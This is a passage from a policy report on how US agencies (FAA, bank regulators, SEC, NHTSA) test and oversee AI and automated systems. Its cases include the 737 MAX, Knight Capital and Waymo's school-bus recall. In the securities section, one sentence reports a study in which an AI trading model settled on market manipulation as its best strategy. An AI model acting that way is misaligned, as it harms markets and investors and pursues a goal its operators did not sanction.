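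*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier European study on this point: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The paper also objects that AI can give different outputs for the same input. That is true of chatbots that choose their words partly at random, but it is much less of a problem for aircraft, because a runway detector with fixed weights can give the same answer to the same picture every time, and engineers can repeat its tests.

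Structural coverage, the last column of the table, poses a different problem because it is too easy to achieve for a neural network. The code that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in loops, so processing a single picture of a runway may execute nearly every line. Tests can therefore reach full coverage without showing whether the network works in snow.

For a network, it is more useful to check whether the training and test pictures cover the conditions in which it will fly. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible positions of an approaching aircraft into 1,000 boxes and found that their data covered about 700 of them. Many of the empty boxes were positions too dangerous to fly on purpose, such as steep approaches from far off to one side. The team also needed more pictures of bad weather, deserts and runways wider than 50 meters. Simulated pictures can fill some gaps,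 but they differ from real ones in ways that may affect the network. The team added a check that flags unfamiliar pictures during flight, but it missed some.

In *Explicate ’78*, written for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C and found that the document often gives no reason why meeting a set of objectives should be enough. Decades of experience with ordinary software make up for much of that. But a company that wants to replace code coverage with data coverage has to show that the new evidence is as good as the old, which is hard if nobody wrote down what the old evidence was meant to prove.

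The problem is smaller at the lower levels. Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction shows that level D mostly concerns whether the finished program meets its top-level requirements. A developer can test a network for that without explaining its weights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have fitted machine learning into the conventional process up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs, but concludes that standard methods are not sufficient above that level. Daedalean's advisory system is therefore at about the limit of the present method.

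### The FAA's plan and the missing standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap does not propose a new legal framework for AI. The agency expects its existing rules to be adequate for "learned" AI, meaning systems whose training ends before they enter service, because those rules already require equipment to do its job and fail safely, whatever technology it uses. But the agency lacks an agreed way to show that a learned system complies. It plans to start with low-risk uses and work upward, and in 2024 it thought methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

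The roadmap gives lower priority to "learning" AI, which continues to change in flight. The FAA could not approve each version in advance, and the roadmap accepts that such systems may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification. "Learned" AI, which does not change in flight, still needs new safety work for every update. The roadmap says this work should be proportionate to the change, but it has no equivalent of FDA's predetermined change plans.

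One idea in the roadmap is to pair a network with a simpler backup that takes over if the network's output leaves a safe range. Engineers could then certify the backup by ordinary means. But the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety should not be the main system. One possible answer is that the backup is safe but clumsy. It might abort every doubtful landing, for example.

Until there is a general method, the FAA handles AI one project at a time. The FAA and the manufacturer work out the criteria in an "issue paper". Where existing standards do not adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA can adopt special conditions, which bind like a rule but only for the design they name. In October 2026, it proposed special conditions for an automated takeoff system on Embraer's E195-E2 jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). They cover the runway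 distance the jet needs, allowing for variation in the speed at which it raises its nose. Automation of this kind need not involve machine learning, but the FAA can also use special conditions for AI.

Such one-off decisions can later become general standards. In June, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* that the agency wanted to write frequently used approvals into its main rules for airliners. By contrast, the special controls FDA writes for one new device apply at once to every later device of that type.

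Industry is meanwhile writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning, designated both ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee, which includes regulators, began work in 2019 and first produced an SAE International analysis of why the existing standards could not be relied on. It opened a draft for comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE lists a later target of June 2027 for supporting information and for an analysis of reinforcement learning, a harder case in which a system learns by trial and error.

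After publication, the FAA must still accept the new standard as a method manufacturers can use. The committee behind DO-178C finished it in November 2011, and regulators formally recognized it in 2013. A similar delay would put recognition of the new standard in about 2028. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that Europe's regulator is moving toward AI requirements for particular areas of aviation. Manufacturers may therefore have to meet European requirements before American ones are settled.

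### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Certifying an airliner takes thousands of findings, and the FAA does not have enough engineers to make them all. Federal law lets it delegate the work to qualified private people. At a large manufacturer, these people form a unit inside the company under an Organization Designation Authorization. They review tests and safety analyses and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complies. The manufacturer pays them. The FAA supervises the unit, chooses which findings to keep for itself and can take back those it has delegated. This makes the arrangement stronger than self-certification, but it is hardly independent evaluation.

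Boeing's 737 MAX showed how badly the arrangement could fail. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, and they tended to push the nose up in certain maneuvers. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS originally worked only in high-speed maneuvers and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. This version relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air.

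Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and as hazardous only in an extreme maneuver. It assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within about four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unwanted tail movement in a simulator, but without the many other warnings that a broken sensor would set off at the same time. House Transportation Committee investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

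The rating mattered because the ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic failures. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 without fully understanding MCAS. Some of its flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, but key certification engineers did not, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The agency had also delegated much of the review to a unit within Boeing. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS, and Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need.

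On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. In December its own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the design, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so, and lifted the order in November 2020.

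Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made several changes:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system that moves the flight controls without a direct command from the pilot, and face civil penalties if they do not.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.
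- The FAA must approve the individuals who do delegated work at large manufacturers, and the companies may not interfere with them.

These changes address what went wrong fairly directly. One weakness is that the limit on delegation still depends on the severity rating, which the manufacturer drafts first. A company that underrates a failure could keep the system outside the limit, unless the FAA learns enough from the required disclosures to question the rating.

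MCAS contained no machine learning, but the same mistaken assumption about pilots could be made about an AI system. Daedalean's advisory system qualifies for level C only because a pilot is supposed to notice wrong guidance by looking out of the window. If pilots came to rely on the system, they might no longer notice, and level C would be too low. According to the current circular, nobody can yet usefully calculate the probability of crew error. It allows a manufacturer to assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, but the manufacturer should check this with pilots and other specialists, and in a simulator if necessary.

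For now, the FAA intends to oversee AI projects itself. In the roadmap, it promised a policy under which manufacturers would disclose any use of AI early on, including in writing certification documents, and the agency would take part directly because the technology is new. The quality of that oversight will depend on the staff the FAA can assign.

### Enough legal power, too little expertise

In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied commercial aviation to test how far existing agencies could govern AI. It found that the FAA's legal powers were broadly sufficient, both for systems on board aircraft and for air traffic control, but that there were gaps in how the agency used them. It called for updated procedures for software assurance, testing, staff training, pilot licensing, cybersecurity and data management. It also identified underlying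 shortages of people who understand AI and of reliable tests for it, and expected other agencies to face the same shortages.

That finding fits the FAA's account reasonably well, except for AI that keeps learning in service, for which the agency thought it might need new rules. The study did not establish whether the shortages would ease. It cited parts of Executive Order 14110 meant to bring experts into government and develop common tests, but after the order was revoked, the FAA had to rely more on its own efforts.

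Those efforts started early but were small. The agency hired a chief scientific adviser for AI in June 2022, according to *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* by Pham (2024), who holds the post. By the time of the roadmap, it had also added several certification specialists with AI experience. It planned to train its own staff and manufacturers' delegated staff in 2025 and to publish its first settled positions on particular uses of AI in early 2026. It set no date for an advisory circular.

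Progress on testing has been slow. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. AI changed a great deal in the almost two years between the end of the research and the report's publication.

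The FAA has been quicker to adopt AI for its own work. Administrator Bryan Bedford said in November 2026 that the agency was considering AI for certification projects, among other uses (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). The agency has also introduced an AI-driven tool for air traffic control. Type certificates cover aircraft designs, not this tool, so the FAA assessed the risks of a system it would itself use. Democrats on the House transportation committee have asked GAO to review how it assessed those risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

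## Banking and securities: supervising a firm's own model testing

A bank can build a model that predicts which borrowers will default and use it to make lending decisions without federal approval. FDA and the FAA decide whether a product may enter use, but bank supervisors review a model after the bank has started using it. They examine how the bank tested the model, who did the testing, and what the bank did about the faults it found. If supervisors never review a particular model, the bank can keep using it.

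The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state banks and insures deposits. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders owned by their members.

Examining a bank's own testing suits an industry in which one firm may run hundreds of models and change them often. An agency that had to approve each model would need a very large staff. The drawback is that the people who test a model usually work for the firm that built it.

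### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance to banks on "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. Bankers call the document SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and rank them by importance, so that a model behind billions of dollars in mortgages got more attention than one that forecast demand for cash machines. People who had not built or used a model, and had no stake in the result, were to validate it by checking whether its logic and data made sense and comparing its predictions with what later happened. Banks were to monitor each model for as long as they used it and review it at least once a year.

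Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers (2%) will default within a year. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 28 either way. If 320 default, the validators have to find out whether the economy worsened, the bank began attracting a different kind of customer, or someone made a mistake in the code.

The agencies also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who were independent enough to be objective and had enough standing in the bank to force a change. As in aviation, these experts could work for the bank itself.

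Most examination findings are confidential, so how well this worked for AI is only partly known. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the best public account. Between 2019 and 2023 the OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks and found that many managed model risks satisfactorily. But some had classified their AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent evaluation and looser controls, and all seven provided limited information on how they checked for bias. Banks rate the risk of their own models, much as Boeing drafted its own severity ratings, and a model wrongly rated low risk gets less of the scrutiny that might reveal the error.

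### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies withdrew and replaced SR 11-7. The new text, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the inventory, the ranking by importance (now called materiality), validation and monitoring, but is less strict about nearly all of them.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks generally, though the FDIC mostly exempted those under $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
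| Who validates | Generally people with no role in building or using the model | People with the right expertise; the rigor of the review matters more than the bank's organization chart |
| Timing | A review of each model at least once a year | Usually validation before first use, with exceptions for urgent business needs; no fixed interval afterwards |
| Generative AI and agents | No mention | Outside the scope |

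The agencies also withdrew several related documents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models among them.

There is a reasonable case for the looser approach. A separate validation department that does not understand neural networks is of little use, and small banks believed they had to validate every model every year, though the OCC had already told community banks that this was a misreading, according to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. But an examiner can find out in an afternoon whether the validators report to the head of lending, while judging whether their work was rigorous takes much longer and requires knowledge of the technology.

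### Generative AI and agents

The April guidance covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor "agentic", a term for systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. In a footnote, the agencies explained that they excluded generative and agentic AI because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management is supposed to determine the right controls for such tools. A bank therefore has federal guidance on how to validate a traditional statistical model that predicts defaults, but not a chatbot that assesses the same borrowers. KPMG (2026) noted that the agencies planned to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

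The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", which comes from a recent executive order and covers everything the government used to call artificial intelligence. Its sixteen components include permitted use, testing, vendor risk and the bank's ability to recover from a failure. It explicitly covers credit decisions.

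The most useful idea in the OCC's framework is to classify a system by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. A bank may also distinguish between a person who approves each action and one who watches a stream of actions and can step in. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC expects the choice between these to depend on consequences, volume, and how easily the bank can reverse a mistake.

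The framework sets no enforceable standards, as Morrison Foerster points out, and almost every sentence about what banks do under it uses "may" or "could". The OCC expects to revise it regularly. Bankers will probably still read it closely, because it lists the questions an examiner is likely to ask.

### Why banks follow guidance that does not bind them

Banks took SR 11-7 seriously because of the powers behind it. Congress has authorized the agencies to examine a bank's records and operations, and to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound" practices. An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential finding that requires the bank to correct the weakness. If the bank does not, the agency can order it to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its managers.

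The OCC and NCUA have used such powers on AI without needing an AI statute. GAO counted 17 matters requiring attention that the OCC had issued over AI since fiscal year 2020. NCUA, which has similar powers over credit unions themselves, wrote to a credit union whose AI program instantly approved loans without steps such as verifying the applicant's income.

The 2026 guidance states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. Criticism can still follow if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. On August 27, 2026, however, the OCC and the FDIC adopted a binding rule that makes that harder to establish. Under the rule, as the OCC (2026) describes it, examiners may issue a matter requiring attention only if one of these applies:

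- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law or regulation.
- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and this has already done material harm to its finances.
- The bank has departed from those standards in a way that, if it continued, could reasonably be expected to do such harm or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

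Anything less is a "supervisory observation", which the bank does not have to act on. Examiners may not demand a plan or even track whether the bank responded.

The agencies wanted examiners to put material financial risks ahead of policies, process and documentation, which is sensible if examiners were spending their time on formatting errors in reports. But model validation consists largely of process and documentation, and its purpose is to find faults before they cost money. An examiner who finds that a bank didn't properly test a new lending model must now also argue that the omission could materially hurt the bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap such policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI-enabled risks.

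### Examining the companies that supply banks

Banks buy much of their technology from outside companies, so a supervisor who could examine only the bank would miss a good deal. Congress addressed this in the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets the banking agencies regulate and examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The agencies can also seek corrections directly from the supplier.

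This power is unusual. FDA has no equivalent route to the developer of a general-purpose model used inside somebody else's software, unless that developer is itself making a device. But the banking power covers only the supplier's service to the bank. The Act mentions work such as sorting checks, bookkeeping and statistical functions, so it plainly covers a company that runs a bank's accounts. It is less certain to cover a developer that sells the same model to banks, law firms and schoolchildren. Even if it does, examiners would be looking at risks to banks and could not use the Act to decide whether the model was safe for the public.

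The agencies are rewriting their guidance on how banks should manage suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a September proposal that is less detailed than the 2023 version but leaves banks liable for what suppliers do on their behalf in regulated activities. Comments are due by December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

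Liability gives a bank reason to question its suppliers closely, but no power to make them answer. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell 2026) reports regulators' complaint that "core" providers, the firms that run banks' central account systems, sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them. Those firms depend on banks for their business. A large AI developer, for which any one bank is a small customer, has less reason to share its records.

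### The gap at credit unions

NCUA can examine how a credit union chooses and monitors its suppliers, but not the suppliers themselves. Congress temporarily gave it the power to examine suppliers ahead of the year 2000 computer problem, then let that power lapse. The lack of this power matters more for AI than for most technology, because credit unions typically lack the resources to build their own AI systems. NCUA officials told GAO that credit unions already use outside AI models for loan decisions, risk management and customer support.

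In 2015 and again in 2025, GAO recommended that Congress grant the power. NCUA counted three GAO reports to this effect since 1999. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the financial regulators, has also asked for it, most recently in the annual report covered by Regulatory Report's *14 key risks for U.S. financial stability cited in council’s annual report* (2024).

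GAO also criticized NCUA's own model guidance, which NCUA last updated in 2016 and which covers only interest-rate risk. For everything else, NCUA's manual referred its examiners to the banking agencies' guidance. That worked as a temporary solution in May 2025, but the banking agencies have since replaced their guidance with a version that excludes generative AI and is meant mainly for institutions far larger than nearly all credit unions. In March 2026, NCUA told GAO that it had launched a web page of AI resources. GAO replied that the page lacked the detailed guidance it had asked for, and kept the recommendation open.

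Opponents of the supplier power argue mainly that it would duplicate existing oversight, since many suppliers also serve banks, and that it could drive suppliers away. NCUA's chairman, Kyle Hauptman, warned GAO that the quality and quantity of services could fall, because banks hold ten times the deposits of credit unions and suppliers concentrate on the bigger market. The Credit Union Connection, which published his remarks, agreed with him.

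A cyberattack in November 2023 weakens the first argument. It hit a company that provided cloud and disaster-recovery services to credit unions. NCUA's inspector general found that the agency could not get any information about it from the banking regulators, because the company served mainly credit unions, according to Regulatory Report (2025). The risk of losing suppliers is harder to dismiss, and nobody seems to have measured it.

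Congress has come close to acting only once in recent years, when a House committee approved a bill in May 2022 that the full House never voted on. In September 2026 Representative Bill Foster introduced another, H.R. 10230, which would give the power to NCUA and to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Defense Credit Union Council opposed it within a day or so, arguing that Congress should first identify the specific gap (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*).

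NCUA told a federal council in about December 2025 that it might no longer need the power. Nine months later, 23 credit unions went offline when a supplier's data center overheated (Pape, 2026, *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline*).

### A bank buys a general-purpose model

Suppose a national bank with $50 billion in assets makes personal loans and pays an AI developer for access to a general-purpose model. The model reads each applicant's payslips and bank statements, works out their income, and suggests a risk grade from 1 to 10. A conventional scoring model then combines the grade with the applicant's credit history, and a loan officer makes the decision.

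No banking law requires the developer to test its model for lending. The developer has probably tested for other things, such as whether the model helps people write malicious software, but the bank can learn little from those results about how the model handles payslips. If the bank wants evidence from the developer, it has to negotiate for that in the contract.

The April guidance covers the scoring model, so the bank should validate it. The guidance does not cover the general-purpose model, but that model's grade is an input to the scoring model, and validators consider the quality of inputs, so it gets some scrutiny. For whatever that validation does not cover, the bank would probably follow the OCC's November framework and write down what the general-purpose model may do, how serious a mistake would be, and when a person must step in.

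Some obligations are binding, including those in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, and it entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, so a bank cannot give only a model's score as its explanation. The Act does not prescribe a test, but a bank that has not tested its model will find it hard to know whether it is complying.

A careful bank could start by testing the model on old applications whose correct details it already knows. If staff check 300 files and find no error in the model's reading of income, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. With 10,000 applications a month, that could still mean almost 100 people with the wrong income on file each month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 files without an error. The bank can also check whether the grade changes when it submits the same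 file several times or changes only the applicant's name.

Checking whether the grades predict default is harder. The bank has repayment records for past borrowers but not for people it turned away. Testing a general-purpose model on old loans can also overstate its accuracy. If its training data run to 2026, it may have learned which employers collapsed in 2020, and will then look better at grading applications from 2019 than it would have been at the time. New loans avoid this problem, but the bank must wait a year or more to see who defaults.

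The bank may never see the model's code, weights or training data, or the developer's full test results. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance. With a general-purpose model, the bank can observe performance but can learn little about design. It may also not know what an update changed, and an update can make all 300 or 3,000 checked files out of date. The most valuable contract terms it could get are probably a frozen version and advance notice of changes.

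An OCC examiner may then ask for the bank's records and find the testing poor. If the bank has lent $200 million this way, or 0.4% of its assets, even heavy losses would be hard to describe as material harm to its finances. Unless the bank has also broken a law, the examiner may be able to offer only an observation, which the bank is free to ignore. The agencies might also be able to examine the developer's service, but NCUA could not do so for a credit union that bought the same product. A lender without a bank charter would mostly be outside these examiners' authority, though not the Federal Trade Commission's.

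### Testing duties in the securities markets

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also leaves most testing to the firms it regulates, but it has put some of the duties into binding rules. In 2014 it adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, which covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies and certain other organizations that operate market systems. These organizations must stress-test their systems' capacity, test their backup arrangements, and promptly report significant failures to the SEC. They must also have "objective personnel" review the systems each year. The reviewers may be employees who did not work on the systems, whereas a listed company's accounts must be checked by outside auditors.

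A different rule, adopted by the SEC in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their systems must check every order before it goes out and block any that exceeds preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests an error. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American stocks, had inadequate controls when its software failed on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 enforcement order, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched the old function on. The old function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more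 orders.

While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

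Better testing of the new code might not have caught this error, since the new code was sound. A simple check just before orders reached the market would have caught it by comparing outgoing orders with those customers had placed. Knight had no such check, and it had not linked its capital limits to the account where the unwanted shares piled up. After the loss, the SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

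Pre-trade limits work even when nobody understands why an AI model placed an order, but they help less if the model misbehaves in small steps. GAO cites a study in which an AI model arrived at market manipulation as its best strategy without being programmed to. Each order in such a scheme could be normal in size and price.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a testing duty aimed much more directly at AI. Brokers and investment advisers would have had to check whether any technology they used to predict or guide investors' behavior put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. The SEC had in mind technology such as a trading app that learned to send customers whatever prompts made them trade most often, and so earned the firm more. Firms would have had to test the technology before using it, after any material change, and periodically.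 They would also have had to eliminate any such conflict they found or neutralize its effect, and telling customers about it would not have been enough.

The industry objected strongly, and partly with good reason. The definition was so broad that it could have covered an ordinary spreadsheet, and critics doubted that the SEC had the power to go beyond disclosure in this way. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. On the same day it dropped plans to extend the 2014 systems regulation to the largest brokers and to make investment advisers check and monitor the companies to which they outsource important work.

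Advisers still owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and the SEC can still examine firms and punish false statements. In 2023 it examined the AI disclosures and governance of about 30 advisers. SEC officials told GAO that most had no comprehensive AI policies and several had misrepresented how they used AI. The SEC brought at least eight AI-related cases in 2023 and 2024, some against firms that had exaggerated their use of AI. The SEC would have a much harder time acting against an adviser that describes its AI accurately but has never tested it for conflicts of interest.

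## Cars and consumer protection: agencies that act mostly after release

Driving software needs no federal approval before it goes on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, writes vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, does not approve products. Unlike bank supervisors, neither agency examines companies regularly, and both mostly learn of faults from crash reports, complaints or the news.

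### Self-certification, and why it leaves out the driving

Under a 1966 law, NHTSA issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The manufacturer certifies that each vehicle complies and can then sell it. NHTSA buys some models afterwards and tests them. This works fairly well for brakes because the standard describes a test that should give the same result whoever runs it, so NHTSA can prove that a manufacturer's certificate is wrong.

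The 1966 law requires safety standards to be practicable and objective, and nobody has written a test for driving as a whole that meets those requirements. Such a test would have to define safe driving as a list of situations, speeds and distances. NHTSA has done this for single skills. For example, its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking sets speeds at which a car must be able to stop for a vehicle or pedestrian ahead. But NHTSA has no standard for software that drives a car across a city, so a company that puts a driverless car on the road certifies its brakes and lights but makes no formal declaration about its driving.

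In July 2026 NHTSA's top official, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency wanted to fill this gap. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA will ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" a driverless car needs, with tests to measure them, and hopes to finish this work before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency is also removing requirements that assume a human driver. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive.

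Until that proposal becomes final, a car without pedals violates the current standards, so its maker needs an exemption. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year, usually for two years, if the maker shows, for example, that the vehicle is about as safe as one that complies. Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026. Tesla did not go through that process for its Cybercab, and by September NHTSA was investigating the cars' use in Austin, according to Bode (2026).

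An exemption from its safety standards is the closest thing NHTSA has to pre-market review, but a company needs one only when its car lacks a required feature, such as a brake pedal, regardless of how good its software is. Waymo's Jaguar robotaxis kept their steering wheels and pedals, so Waymo could put them on the road without an exemption.

### Crash reports, compulsory questions and recalls

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and sent the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026).

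When NHTSA suspects a defect, it can demand documents, data and answers. If a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must conduct a recall, notifying NHTSA and the owners and fixing the problem for free. Manufacturers usually decide to do a recall themselves, often during an investigation. If a company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but the company can fight the order in court, where the agency has to prove that the defect exists and is dangerous. In a software recall, the fix may be just a wireless update.

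### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the leading operator of paid robotaxis in the United States. In mid-September 2025 it updated the software in most of its fleet, changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and emergency vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave this explanation in the filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

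On September 22 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus and then down its other side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report, because its standing order covers crashes and the car had not hit anyone. The agency opened an investigation on October 17 with only this incident on file. Investigators judged it highly likely that there had been others, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

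By then, Waymo's engineers had noticed that their cars were passing school buses more often. On October 30 an internal committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next scheduled update, and every affected car had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known incident. Waymo did not need NHTSA's permission to release either the faulty software or the correction.

Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had documented 19 incidents in all and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were going to and from school. Topka, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to, and whether it would file a recall.

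The agency followed up on December 3 with a compulsory request, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for video of each incident, the path the software had planned, and copies of Waymo's own tests and analyses. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which was needed to tell whether 19 incidents was a high rate or a very low one. Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 a day for not answering, to a maximum of about $139 million.

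Waymo's safety board had decided on a recall the day before, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software and needed no further work. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The incidents continued. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Human drivers in five other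 vehicles also passed the bus. But the Waymo's error was different from the one the company had described in its recall. Software that makes a car wait for a flashing school bus does little to prevent an error like this, where a remote assistant wrongly reports that the signals are off.

In November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential in its public file, so outsiders cannot work out whether the rate fell. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents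 It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

Waymo handled two other faults in 2026 more cautiously. It tightened its weather restrictions after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and kept working on a permanent fix (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving because the cars could enter closed construction zones at speed, according to NHTSA. Such restrictions protect people before anyone knows whether new software works. Austin's school district had asked for a restriction, but the January incident shows that Waymo was still driving there at school pickup time.

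### The safety case bills in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to develop a safety case, according to BillTrack50. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle's automated driving does not create unreasonable risk. The bill would apply to systems that do all of the driving in at least some conditions, including some that may ask a human to take over. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* notes that it would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of such vehicles.

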